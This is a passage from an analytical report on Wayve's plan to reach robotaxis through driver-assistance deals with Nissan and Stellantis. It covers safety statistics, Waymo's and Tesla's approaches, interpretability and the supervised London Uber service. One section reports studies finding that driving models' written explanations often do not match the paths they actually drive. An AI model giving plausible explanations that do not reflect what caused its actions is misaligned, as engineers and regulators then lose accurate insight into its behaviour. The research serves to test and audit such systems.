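6. Update. Nissan decides when its customers receive the new version, and in some cases an approval authority may have to agree. The London robotaxis could receive the improvement sooner, because they do not depend on Nissan's release schedule.

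Nissan controls or shares control of every step except training, and its contract may limit what Wayve can do in training. Tesla can run the whole process itself.

Wayve has a good argument for sharing data. It wrote in June 2025 that each partner provides only a small amount, too little to train a capable driving model alone. A carmaker that contributes its recordings benefits from everyone else's. The argument will weaken for any carmaker that has a million equipped cars and does not want to improve its competitors' products. Wayve also offers carmakers tools for learning from their own fleets, so a large carmaker could try to keep some of the improvements to itself.

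### Finding rare events and proving safety

The best reason to want private cars is the distance they cover. The following fleets are invented.

| | Private cars, supervised | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 500,000 | 200 |
| Miles per vehicle each year | 10,000, with the system on for 30 percent | 50,000 |
| Total miles with the system on each year | 1.5 billion | 10 million |
| Encounters with an event that happens once in 50 million miles | 30 a year | One every five years |
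| Time to log 275 million miles | Under ten weeks | 27.5 years |

The private cars cover 150 times the distance that the robotaxis do. If carpets fall off lorries once in 50 million miles, the robotaxi company could wait five years for its first example, while the private cars would encounter 30 a year. If Nissan's customers agreed to share only a tenth of the recordings, Wayve would still get three a year. This is a real advantage, although many of the miles would be on motorways, which are less useful for training a city robotaxi.

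The 275 million miles in the last row come from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND. They asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as people. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of covering n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distance at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

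n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a one-in-20 chance of driving about 275 million miles without killing anyone. A fleet that does so has shown, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

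This is also the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the rate for American drivers. Britain's death rate per mile is roughly half America's, so showing that a system matches British drivers would take about twice the distance.

The private fleet in the table would drive more than 275 million miles in its first ten weeks. But even if nobody died, Wayve would have shown only that its software was safe with a driver supervising it.

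Suppose that once every five million miles the software makes a mistake that will kill someone unless the driver catches it, and that drivers catch 98 percent of these mistakes. There would be 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, which is much better than the American average. If Wayve removed the drivers and nothing else changed, there would be 20 deaths per 100 million miles, about 18 times the average, so an excellent supervised record wouldn't show that the software is safe enough for a robotaxi.

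Engineers can try to separate the two by studying each takeover and simulating what the car would have done by itself. This is useful, but it leaves several gaps:

- Drivers take over for many reasons, including impatience, so the number of takeovers is a poor measure of danger.
- Drivers may switch the system off in snow or outside a busy school. The recorded miles then leave out some of the situations that a driverless car would have to handle.
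- The simulation has to predict how other people would have reacted to a mistake that never happened.
- Each update changes the software, so miles that an older version drove become weaker evidence about the new one.

Kendall accepts that testing is difficult. He told Sequoia Capital that measurement was one of the main areas for further research, including simulators realistic enough to be useful at scale.

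Driverless miles show how the car performs without a human driver, and a company needs far fewer of them to assess ordinary crashes than fatal ones. By Kalra and Paddock's method, about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show an injury rate no worse than the reported human one. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Over 50 million miles, that is about 64 crashes instead of about 200, a difference too large to be due to chance.

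Fatality rates are harder to establish, even for Waymo. At the American rate, human drivers would cause about two deaths in 200 million miles, roughly the distance Waymo had covered by August 2026. That is too few deaths to show much about whether a fleet is safer. A company therefore has to combine driverless miles with other evidence and start carrying passengers before it can be sure of its fatality rate.

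### What driverless operation still needs

A driverless Level 4 car has to drive better than an L2++ car and also do the other things a human driver does.

| Requirement | Private car with L2++ | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | The driver can respond when a part fails | Backup brakes, steering, power and computing keep the car under control |
| Safe stops | The driver can decide where to stop | The car has to choose a safe place and reach it, perhaps with a broken sensor |
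| Remote help | The driver works out what to do | Staff elsewhere advise a confused car |
| Safety case | Shows that an ordinary driver can supervise the system safely | Shows that the car is safe with nobody ready to take over |

Stopping safely is difficult. If mud covers the front camera in a tunnel, stopping immediately could cause a crash, but so could continuing to the exit with impaired vision. The car has to detect which abilities it has lost and choose the less dangerous option. Private cars might supply recordings of good places to stop, but few examples of a car handling its own failures, because the driver would usually take over.

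When a Waymo cannot interpret a situation, it can request guidance from remote staff, but the car stays in control of the driving, according to The Autopian. The article also mentioned a robotaxi that could not interpret a school bus. A robotaxi company needs enough staff to answer such requests quickly, and software that can use their advice. It will learn little about either from private cars, because their drivers are already in the car.

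A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Data from private cars can contribute evidence of which events occur and how often. The company still has to test the backup systems, safe stops and remote help in the vehicle it intends to use as a robotaxi.

### Cheaper sensors, for competitors too

If carmakers fit the same sensors to millions of cars, the price should fall for robotaxis as well. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that most of the industry, apart from Tesla, had settled on his recommended combination of cameras, radar and lidar. He contrasted these mass-produced parts with the expensive equipment that robotaxi companies add to finished cars.

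Hardware prices have fallen, as Kendall expected, but his competitors benefit too. Dolgov said on the Cheeky Pint podcast that a decent car radar now costs tens of dollars and that lidar is following the same trend. He said the hardware on Waymo's newest vehicle costs a fraction of what the previous generation did, and is comparable to "a fancy ADAS system", meaning advanced driver assistance. Waymo has reduced its hardware costs without selling driver assistance, partly because carmakers' orders have made the parts cheaper for every buyer.

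Private cars may also have too few sensors to help much. A carmaker under pressure to cut costs could leave out lidar because a person supervises the driving. Dolgov said cameras were a reasonable choice for an assistance product, but that weak sensing in a fully autonomous car gives "a safety curve that flattens out way too early" (Electrek, 2026). Kendall similarly thinks cameras alone can reach human-level driving, but wants radar and lidar to go beyond it.

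Wayve's network could still learn how people and traffic behave from a camera-only car's recordings, but not how a wet road or a dark coat appears in lidar data. Selling more of these cars also does not reduce the cost of the backup brakes and steering that only driverless cars need.

### Money and trust

Licence income could eventually pay for robotaxi development, but the private-car business has probably already helped indirectly, by attracting investment. Nissan's production contracts gave investors a reason to believe in Wayve before the February 2026 funding round, and Wayve can spend the money it raised on both driver assistance and robotaxis.

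Selling driver assistance to carmakers funds the robotaxi but could also delay it, because that business uses up money and staff. Nissan and Stellantis have launch dates, while the robotaxi agreements are looser. An engineer who could fix either a problem in the Nissan Elgrand or one that appears only when nobody is in the driver's seat will often fix the Elgrand first because of the contract.

Driver assistance may build public trust in robotaxis, though this benefit is the hardest to measure. In an American Automobile Association poll that Auto Express cited in 2024, 66 percent of respondents said they feared autonomous vehicles. People who have watched their own car handle a difficult junction may be more willing to ride in a driverless one.

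But more supervised cars also mean more crashes to report. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical reading of American crash reports, counted 950 crashes from January to September 2026 in which airbags deployed in Teslas using driver assistance. The count alone doesn't show whether the software was at fault, but headline writers rarely make that distinction. A year with many crashes in supervised cars using Wayve's software could make passengers and regulators more suspicious of its robotaxis.

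### Waymo's objection

In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo called improving a driver-assistance system until it becomes fully autonomous "a false summit", a point that looks like the top of a mountain from below but isn't.

Dolgov made the argument most fully on the Cheeky Pint podcast. He said it is now easy to take an existing AI model that understands images and text, train it to produce paths for a car, and get something that drives well in normal conditions. He said that might be enough for driver assistance but is "orders of magnitude" short of what driverless operation requires, and that each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, takes ten times as much work.

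Dolgov says the later nines also require different work. A company needs a realistic simulator in which other road users react to the car, and a "critic", a model that judges whether the car behaved well. Waymo adds readable information about objects and roads to its learned system so it can run simulations efficiently and check the car's plans. It also says driving with nobody on board reveals situations that a human supervisor would have handled without noticing.

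Waymo has an obvious interest in this conclusion. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with a long head start, and that Waymo's experience does not settle the debate. Dolgov's position was also more careful than the "false summit" slogan. He said that some driver assistance work does help, and he did not rule out getting from driver assistance to a robotaxi, though he called it "a qualitative jump".

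Waymo's history also makes supervised driving look more useful than the slogan suggests. Kalra and Paddock noted that Google's cars, which later became Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015, in an industry that almost always put a trained operator behind the wheel. Waymo started with people in its cars, but it was aiming for driverless operation from the beginning, and its operators were employees who could report what had gone wrong.

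The objection is therefore strongest against a company that sells driver assistance and waits for it to become good enough for robotaxis. Wayve is also building world models and preparing Level 4 vehicles with Nissan and Stellantis, which is some of the separate work Dolgov has in mind. To the extent that Wayve succeeds because of that work, though, less of its success will have come from private cars.

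### Tesla and Momenta

Tesla has tested the route from driver assistance to robotaxis more thoroughly than anyone. In October 2020 it began letting selected customers use supervised driving software on city streets, and it can learn from a very large fleet. Its robotaxi service opened in June 2025 with 10 to 12 supervised Model Ys.

Tesla took more than a year to remove the supervisors from most of its fleet. In July 2026, it reported 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). In August, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, described slow progress but wrote that the Austin fleet now appeared to be operating fully autonomously. By 3 September, Tesla had passed a million miles without safety monitors in the cars, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one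 million* (James, 2026).

Growth has been fast since then. For one week in October, Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's, although Waymo was still driving seven times as far nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). On 2 December Tesla announced that it had reached 10 million autonomous miles, but it did not make clear how many of them were supervised (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). A crowd-sourced count put the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles, including Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals.

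Tesla shows that a company that began with driver assistance can reach driverless operation, but it is less clear that Tesla has done so safely. At the human rate in the Waymo study, 4.06 crashes per million miles, people would average about 1.5 crashes in 380,000 miles and would have none about one time in five. "Zero notable incidents" over that distance is therefore weak evidence of safety, and its meaning depends on what Tesla counts as notable.

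Motorhead interpreted the later crash reports much less favourably, finding that robotaxi crashes had risen faster than miles driven and that remote operators had intervened five times. The writer is a critic of Tesla, and crash rates from a young fleet can change quickly. Still, the crash reports are a better guide to safety than Tesla's total mileage.

Tesla's example also applies only partly to Wayve. Tesla designs the cars, chooses which recordings to collect and sends out the updates. Even with that control, it took almost five years to get from customers' first supervised city driving to its first supervised robotaxi rides. Wayve starts with more advanced AI methods than Tesla had in 2020, but it has to agree each step with carmakers.

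Momenta, a Chinese company, has a business more like Wayve's. It supplies driver-assistance software to carmakers and develops robotaxis, and it expects data from the driver-assistance business to improve its robotaxis. In May 2025 Uber and Momenta said they planned to offer robotaxis outside China and the United States, starting in Europe in 2026 with safety operators on board. They later chose Munich as the first city.

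The plan shows that Uber took a second supplier with this approach seriously. But as with Wayve, supervised rides in Munich would leave open whether private cars had helped, because Momenta could reach that stage with data from its own test cars. To show that private cars helped, Momenta would have to publish something like a comparison of software trained with and without customers' recordings. Neither company has done so.

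### The robotaxi came first

Wayve's software reached ride-hailing passengers before private car owners, the reverse of the order Kendall described in 2024. From September 2026, Uber passengers in London could ride in cars driven by the software, with a safety operator on board. The first private cars with the software are due from Nissan in its fiscal 2027, which begins in April 2027, and Stellantis's first are due in 2028.

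None of the data behind the London service can have come from customers' cars running the AI Driver, because there were no such cars. Wayve also trains on recordings from carmakers, and some of these may exist only because of the driver-assistance deals, so the deals could already have helped. But recordings of people driving ordinary cars do not show where Wayve's software goes wrong.

For the next year or more, Wayve's robotaxi work may help its driver assistance more than the reverse. A safety operator in London can explain why she took over, and Wayve can change what the robotaxis record without asking thousands of owners. The lessons could improve the Elgrand before its first customer drives it.

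Private cars will take time to catch up as a source of driving data. If Nissan sold a hypothetical 50,000 equipped cars evenly over the first year, and each covered 3,000 miles a year with the system on, they would log about 75 million miles in that year. That would be enough to find many rare events, but if sales start in early 2028, most of the recordings would not reach Wayve until late that year or 2029. If Wayve removes the safety operators in London before then, it will do so without the customer data that Kendall's plan was supposed to provide.

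## Nissan's call for clarity and the checking of a learned driver, July 2026

Nearly seven months after signing its contracts with Wayve, Nissan was "still trying to get comfortable with the system's safety approach", Norihiko Shirouzu of Reuters wrote in an article that Claims Journal republished on 1 July 2026. Eiichi Akashi, Nissan's technology chief, said his team was assessing the software closely before the Elgrand launch. He called it the "most advanced", but also "difficult to peer into".

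Akashi described the difficulty of seeing how the software makes its decisions. He did not use the word "clarity", announce a formal demand, or mention liability or commercial terms. Shirouzu's own phrase, "safety approach", is broader and appears just after Waymo's argument that a learned driver needs rules and maps around it, so Nissan may also have had doubts about the checks that surround Wayve's network.

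The article contains no direct reply from Wayve. Vijay Badrinarayanan, the Wayve vice-president, argued in it that pre-programmed safety rules fail in situations nobody predicted. That is a reason to expect the car to behave well, but it does not give Nissan a way to find out why the car did something. Other coverage that summer did not resolve this either. Autocar described the duplicate systems in Nissan's Tokyo robotaxi, but a second set of brakes would still carry out a bad decision.

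In its September 2025 release, Nissan said the software could make accurate decisions in complex situations "like an experienced and attentive human". This is compatible with Akashi's remark, because an engineer can see that a car makes good decisions without knowing how it makes them. Akashi also does not appear to have been preparing to cancel the project. In October, Nissan chose the French company Valeo as the main system supplier for the new ProPILOT (Leggett, 2026, *Valeo selected by Nissan as partner for ProPILOT*).

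### One hard stop

Edmunds' *An AI-Powered Nissan Ariya Drove Me Around Tokyo* describes the kind of decision Akashi's team has to assess. Nissan's prototype braked hard when a pedestrian ran onto a crossing. Two blocks later, it slowed slightly before another crossing, where a tall truck hid the pavement. The reporter thought a good driver would have done the same both times.

Suppose a customer's Elgrand approaches a crossing like the second one at 40 km/h and brakes hard, but nobody is there. The driver behind stops just short of the Elgrand's bumper, and the customer complains to Nissan.

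| Possible cause | What would need fixing | Who would probably fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The network was wary of the hidden pavement but overreacted | Training | Wayve |
| The network mistook a shadow for a person | Training | Wayve |
| A false lidar reading set off Nissan's collision avoidance | The sensor or its software | Nissan or a supplier |
| The control software turned a gentle slowdown into a hard stop | Vehicle control | Nissan or a supplier |

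All four would feel much the same to the driver. Nissan has to find out which one it was, how often it will happen again, and whether fixing it would make the car slower to brake for real pedestrians.

The car's recordings would narrow down the possible causes. If the network planned a gentle stop but the car braked hard, the fault lies in a later stage of the system. The recordings would also help show whether hard braking was necessary. From 40 km/h, a car braking gently at 2 metres per second squared stops in about 31 metres, while one braking hard at 7 stops in about 9. If the network planned a hard stop while the crossing was still 30 metres away, the car did not need to brake that hard to stop in time.

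But an engineer could not distinguish between the first two causes using the recordings alone, because Wayve's network does not have to produce the list of objects that the engineer could check in a modular car.

### Pictures from inside the network

One remedy is to make the network produce readable intermediate outputs. Engineers can attach small networks to its internal representation and train them to convert it into, for example, an overhead view of nearby road users. The "safety map" of unfolding traffic that Reuters mentioned may be similar, but Wayve has not explained how it works.

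If the Elgrand's map showed a person beside the truck, the engineers would suspect a false detection. If it showed an empty crossing with a risky area behind the truck, they would suspect too much caution. Even a simple display can explain a car's puzzling behavior, as Nissan's Tetsuya Iijima found when his car would not move because of a cyclist he had not seen.

Such a map shows what information the network contains, but not which information determined the path. The network could represent a phantom pedestrian but have braked because the truck's brake lights were on. It could also have reacted to something the engineers never thought to put on the map.

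### Explanations in words

Wayve has also tried having its software explain itself in language. When it launched LINGO-1, Wayve presented it as a way to tell drivers how its AI was making decisions (Fortune, 2023). In September 2026, *New MIT Study Explores Improving Autonomous Driving Tech* (Chemello, 2026) described a research program outside Wayve that tells a person what it saw and what it was doing.

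After the hard stop, such a system might report that it braked because the truck was hiding the crossing. The owner would probably accept that, but Nissan's engineers should be more careful, because an explanation can be plausible without describing what caused the braking.

Several groups tested this in 2026 on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images, write some reasoning and produce a path for the car. The most direct test is by Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They took four models, changed the reasoning each had written, and measured how far the path moved. For example, they replaced a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with one saying that the road was clear. Any change of wording can disturb a model a little, so they also tried a paraphrase with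 the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

effect of meaning = shift after changing the meaning − shift after a paraphrase

In Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting the decision in the written reasoning moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres, so the reasoning had some influence, but much less than the images. The content of the reasoning mattered even less in two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, where deleting the text or replacing it with dots had about five times as much effect as changing its content.

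An explanation could be accurate without influencing the path, just as a passenger can correctly describe a driver's actions. So Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's path matched the direction given in its reasoning, using scenes in which the reasoning committed the car to moving left or right.

| Model and dataset | Scenes | Path matched the stated direction |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA on DriveLM | 202 | 187 (93 percent) |
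| AutoVLA on PhysicalAI-AV | 74 | 66 (89 percent) |
| Alpamayo-R1 on PhysicalAI-AV | 121 | 59 (49 percent) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 on PhysicalAI-AV | 155 | 71 (46 percent) |

The two Alpamayo models did no better than chance. The test is a little harsh, because a car that edges left on a right-hand bend may still end up to the right of where it started. But the models' results differ widely, and AutoVLA's good result shows that stated reasons can be a useful guide to what a car does. A carmaker would have to measure how well the stated reasons match the driving for the model it is buying.

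The researchers also edited the camera images to erase the object in each model's stated reason, such as a stopped truck. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, which is encouraging, but the new path did not always match the reasoning.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell which parts of a road scene affect the car's driving. At a junction, a green light may be the reason the car is moving, a pedestrian at the kerb would matter only after stepping out, and a parked car may be irrelevant. Ten driving models and three general ones answered 7,285 questions about such differences. Guessing would score 45.8 percent. The best model, a general one, scored 70.6 percent, and four scored below chance, partly because unreadable answers counted as wrong. Across the 13 models, answering well had almost no correlation with predicting the car's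 path accurately (r = −0.1).

One of the four was SimLingo, a research model that Wayve staff helped to develop. It scored 34 percent, though this is weak evidence about the AI Driver. *SimLingo* (2025) had warned that a driving model's answers are useful only if they agree with its actions, and introduced a training task to align the two. The model's developers worked in a simulator, so the benchmark's real street scenes may have put it at a disadvantage.

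Asking a model to reason more may only make it stop more often. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained five models on accident videos, with and without a step in which the model considers how the accident could have been avoided. With that step, one model's success rate rose from 22 to 46 percent on clips where it should stop, but fell from 59 to 45 percent on clips where it should keep going. Hiding the object that caused the accident changed the models' decisions about as often as hiding an irrelevant one, whereas people changed theirs only when the cause was hidden. A model like this might stop at the Elgrand's crossing and give a sensible explanation about hidden pedestrians, although nothing in the scene had prompted either.

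None of these studies tested Wayve's product, which may do better, but Nissan would be wise to treat a spoken explanation as a suggestion about where to look. A convincing but wrong explanation could be worse than none, because engineers might spend weeks adjusting how cautious the car is when a shadow had caused the problem.

### Replaying the stop

Simulation lets engineers test a suspected cause by removing it. Wayve's *GAIA-2* can recreate an existing scene, and engineers can then change one thing at a time, such as removing the shadow, moving the truck, or putting a child behind it. If the car still brakes hard without the shadow but not after the truck is moved, the truck is the likelier cause. This largely answers Akashi, because it tests what the car's decision depends on without requiring anyone to interpret the network.

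The answer depends on how realistic the simulation is, because if the edited patch of road looks slightly unnatural, the network may react to that rather than to the edit itself. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Wayve's newer GAIA-3 cut the rejection rate for synthetic tests to a fifth. That should make large test runs more practical, but a test that passes Wayve's quality checks can still wrongly predict how a real driver would respond.

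Replay is also the best way to check an update. Retraining a network can change its behaviour in any situation, whereas engineers who edit a rule in a modular system have some idea which situations the change will affect. The self-driving company Waabi argues that repeatable tests are critical for comparing software releases, and that physical test tracks cannot provide them consistently. In simulation, Wayve can test the old and new versions with exactly the same truck and crossing.

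Suppose the update reduces needless hard stops from 40 to 10 in 1,000 replays with an empty crossing. In another 1,000 replays where a child runs out, late braking rises from two cases to five. Nissan should reject the update, even though the owner who complained would be happier with it.

The number of replays matters as well. If a new version brakes needlessly in 1 percent of scenes like this, its chance of passing 300 in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so a clean run of 300 is good evidence that the rate is below 1 percent. But if 50,000 Elgrands each pass one such crossing a day, a 1 percent rate would still mean 500 needless hard stops daily. Wayve would need about 150,000 clean replays to show with the same confidence that the average is no more than one a day, and those replays would have to resemble the crossings customers meet.

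Such numbers make the computing power needed for simulation important. Waymo (2026) describes a version of its own world model that needs less computing power and can run longer scenes at large scale, so Waymo, a competitor of Wayve, is investing in the same kind of test.

### Safety limits outside the network

A carmaker can also limit what the network may do, regardless of how it reaches its decisions. 日経ビジネス電子版's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026) describes an Nvidia design in which a conventional system and a learned one each propose a path, and a separate layer compares the paths and picks one. At the same industry event in Tokyo, a PwC consultant said that combining rules for safety with learning for judgement had become the mainstream approach.

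The rules can include traffic law. Larkin (2026), in *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving*, described a project to turn traffic laws into a form that software can check, with an explanation of each result. The companies behind it, Forvia Hella's Ignite and Oxford Semantic Technologies, hope to sell it. Such a check could confirm that the Elgrand was right to slow down at a crossing it could not see, but would be less useful for deciding whether the car braked too hard.

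Nissan might instead allow hard braking only when the lidar or radar confirms that something is in the way. That rule would have prevented the stop if the network had caused it, but might not have if the cause was a false lidar reading. The rule could also delay useful braking. If a ball rolls out from behind the truck, a good driver brakes at once, expecting a child to follow, and a well-trained network may do so too. Under the rule, the car would not brake hard until the child was in view.

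Badrinarayanan had this sort of case in mind when he told Reuters that programmed logic "becomes brittle". Waymo also uses a learned driver, but it kept its rules and maps and told Reuters that such models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale".

Wayve's objection is convincing against rules that try to prescribe the right response to every situation. It is weaker against a simple limit, such as rejecting any path that runs through an object the lidar has measured. Nissan can test that limit on its own and state exactly what it prevents, even without understanding the network. The limit doesn't prevent mistakes it was not written for, and it depends on the lidar being right.

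Modular systems are also harder to explain than their supporters sometimes imply. If the object list contained a pedestrian who wasn't there, the engineer would know which module had failed. That is useful, and Wayve has no equally simple substitute. But that module is usually a neural network too, so the engineer would still have to work out why it detected a pedestrian. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, would not call either approach safer when Reuters asked.

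### A case for selling the car

Nissan needs a safety case before it can sell the Elgrand, but not a complete account of the network's reasoning. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that Wayve's architecture had to be "functionally safe" and able to support a "robust behavioral safety case". Functional safety deals with faults, such as a computer that stops working. The behavioural case has to cover wrong decisions made when every part of the car works, as in the first two causes of the hard stop.

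For the Elgrand, part of the argument might run like this:

- Claim: needless hard braking is rare enough, and mild enough, that it does not make the car unreasonably dangerous.
- Evidence: replays at hidden crossings, drives on public roads, and tests of the limits on braking.
- Assumption: the driver can overrule a needless stop by pressing the accelerator.
- Reason for doubt: a hard stop from 40 km/h takes less than two seconds, so many drivers would react too late.

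The customer's complaint is evidence against the claim. Nissan would have to decide whether it had underestimated the rate or its tests had left out that kind of crossing. *Safety is our business*, from Oxa, another British developer, describes a safety case as something that continually generates evidence. That is a sensible standard for Wayve, because its software will keep changing after the cars are sold.

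Any safety case is limited because the people who write it choose its claims. If nobody at Nissan or Wayve thinks of trucks beside crossings, even a thorough safety case can miss the problem. Nissan therefore has good reason to want access to the model and the tests, not just a report from Wayve that the software passed.

### Who answers for a fault

The person supervising the Elgrand is legally responsible for how it drives, but Nissan must still sell a safe car. If the hard stops turned out to be a safety defect, the owner would expect Nissan to fix it, and Nissan would normally have to organise the recall. Wayve could write the fix, but Nissan would have to be satisfied that it worked and install it in the cars.

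In Japan, the insurer Sompo described a two-stage process for handling accidents involving automated cars, 日経ビジネス電子版 reported. It first compensates the victim quickly under the existing liability rules. It then investigates the cause and tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Sompo's optional policies also automatically include cover for victims of accidents that nobody can explain.

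If the driver behind the Elgrand had been hurt, they might have been compensated long before anyone knew why the Elgrand had braked. The companies would then have had to divide the cost. Nissan integrates the system and Wayve supplies the network. Leggett reported Valeo's role only in October, after Akashi spoke. Nissan and Wayve have not published their terms for sharing the cost of a crash or recall. Whatever those terms are, Nissan would find it hard to claim money from Wayve if it could not show that the network was at fault.

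If the hard stops in Nissan's cars came from Wayve's shared base model, Stellantis's cars might have the same problem. One carmaker's complaint could then help protect another's customers, if the contracts let Wayve share what it has learned.

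## Supervised robotaxis in London and the Tokyo pilot, August to December 2026

Wayve and Uber began using the AI Driver to carry paying passengers while Nissan was still assessing it for the Elgrand. Their London service opened on 3 September 2026, with a safety operator in the driver's seat of every car. Transport for London (TfL) had licensed the cars a month earlier.

### Booking a ride

According to Wayve's announcement, passengers request an UberX, Uber Electric or Uber Comfort as usual, and the app may match them with a Wayve car at no extra cost. The app shows the fare in advance, and passengers who prefer an ordinary Uber can switch before the car arrives. Passengers can also turn on a setting that raises their chance of getting a Wayve car, and more than 140,000 Londoners had done so by the launch, according to CoRRiENTE's *WayveとUber、英国初の自動運転配車サービスをロンドンで開始。年内には東京にも展開へ* (2026).

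Passengers unlock the doors with their phones and start the trip themselves. A screen, which supports 64 languages, shows the car's planned path. The operator could easily unlock the doors and start the trip, so Uber seems to be preparing for a service without an operator.

The service covers all of London except the airports, but with very few cars. TfL approved up to 15 for a one-year trial, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). Most reports give the fleet size as 15, but Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, counted 12 cars at the launch, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers. London covers about 600 square miles, so a fleet of 15 is one car for every 40 square miles.

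Wayve and Uber have not published the number of trips, the distance covered, how often operators took over or whether there were any crashes. The figures Uber's chief executive gave for its network allow a rough estimate of trips and distance. If each of the 15 cars made 25 trips a day, with an assumed average of five miles per trip, the fleet would carry passengers nearly 1,900 miles a day. At that rate, giving each of the 140,000 people one ride would take just over a year.

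By early December the total would be about 170,000 miles. Human drivers would average fewer than one crash over that distance, at the rate given in the independent study of Waymo, so even a record without crashes would be weak evidence of safety. A list of takeovers, with the operator's reason for each, would be far more informative at this stage.

### What passengers and other drivers saw

*Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026), a New York Times account published in The Irish Times, describes a ride with Alex Kendall two days before the launch. The car drove past Westminster Abbey and the Houses of Parliament, and through pedestrian crossings and roadworks. The operator kept his hands on his lap while the steering wheel turned.

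Olivia Solon of Bloomberg rode on a wet morning that week and described the operator's hands hovering over the wheel, according to The Next Web's *Britain built a legal route to driverless taxis in May*. An operator with hovering hands can correct a mistake sooner, so hand position matters when judging how much the car does alone.

Phil Farrelly, a black-cab driver, told The New York Times that about two weeks before the launch he turned into a traffic jam near Tower Bridge. He said two autonomous vehicles were stuck facing each other on a one-lane road until their safety drivers took over. He did not say whose cars they were, and several companies were testing in London.

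The incident is still useful as an example because it is ordinary. Wayve's GAIA-1 world model had generated a similar encounter in which one vehicle reversed to let the other through, but on the street both cars apparently waited. If neither car had had a driver, remote staff would have had to resolve the standoff while traffic built up behind the cars.

### Why the cars are Fords

The cars are electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es, the same model that Dickmann rode in near Stuttgart. A photo caption in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Autonomes Fahren* describes them as Mustangs converted for self-driving. Ford does not license Wayve's software, and neither company has announced an agreement to supply cars or develop them together. Wayve therefore appears to have chosen the model because it was suitable, not because of a partnership with Ford.

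The London service is an odd fit with Wayve's strategy of leaving cars and drivers to other companies. Wayve obtained the vehicle licences (Burnett, 2026, *Tech firm Wayve given TfL's first licence for self-driving private hire cars*), and newmobility.news' *London clears Wayve and Uber for supervised robotaxi rides* (2026) describes the safety drivers as Wayve's. Uber was supposed to own and operate the fleets. The expense is minor for 15 cars, and Wayve can decide what they record and when they get new software, which it can't do with Nissan's cars.

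The Mach-E launch offers some support for Wayve's claim that its software is not tied to one carmaker, because Wayve carried paying passengers without any announced help from Ford. But Wayve had been driving Mach-Es for some time, so the launch doesn't show how quickly it can adapt to a new car. The Nissan LEAF in Tokyo will be a better test because it has a different computer and adds lidar.

The choice of car also shows how few vehicles are ready for driverless operation. Autonomous Vehicle International lists surround cameras and radar on the Mach-E but does not list lidar, which Kendall recommends for driverless cars. Wayve has not described any backup brakes or steering on the Mach-E. Nissan was still developing those systems for the LEAF in March, and nobody has announced an order for Stellantis's L4-Ready vehicles.

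If regulators let Wayve remove its London operators tomorrow, it would probably need different cars first.

### Two ways to license a robotaxi in Britain

Wayve and Uber used the same licensing system as London's minicabs. The operator, driver and vehicle must all hold licences from the same authority. Uber already had an operator's licence and Wayve's safety drivers had theirs, so only the cars still needed licences. TfL inspected the cars and licensed them as private-hire vehicles, but not as automated vehicles.

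The rides also follow the government's code of practice for trials. Simon Connick, a transport department official, explained the code in a letter to the London Assembly, *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026). A suitably licensed person must always be "ready, able, and willing to take control". The code is not law, though a court may consider whether a company followed it. If a Wayve car runs a red light, the person in the driver's seat is responsible, even though the software was driving.

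Since 15 May 2026, companies have also been able to apply for an Automated Passenger Services (APS) permit for taxi-like and bus-like services using self-driving vehicles. The permit can cover trials with or without a safety driver.

| | Private-hire licence | APS permit |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the driver's seat | Required | Not required, if the vehicle has the other approvals |
| Who decides | TfL | The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), with TfL's consent |
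| How long it lasts | One year for each vehicle | Up to 12 to 18 months during the pilot phase |
| Status in London in December 2026 | Wayve and Uber carry passengers | No company has announced a permit |

The permit alone is not enough to take the driver out. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads*, a law firm's guide, sets out the other approvals:

1. The vehicle needs approval and registration for British roads, like any other car.

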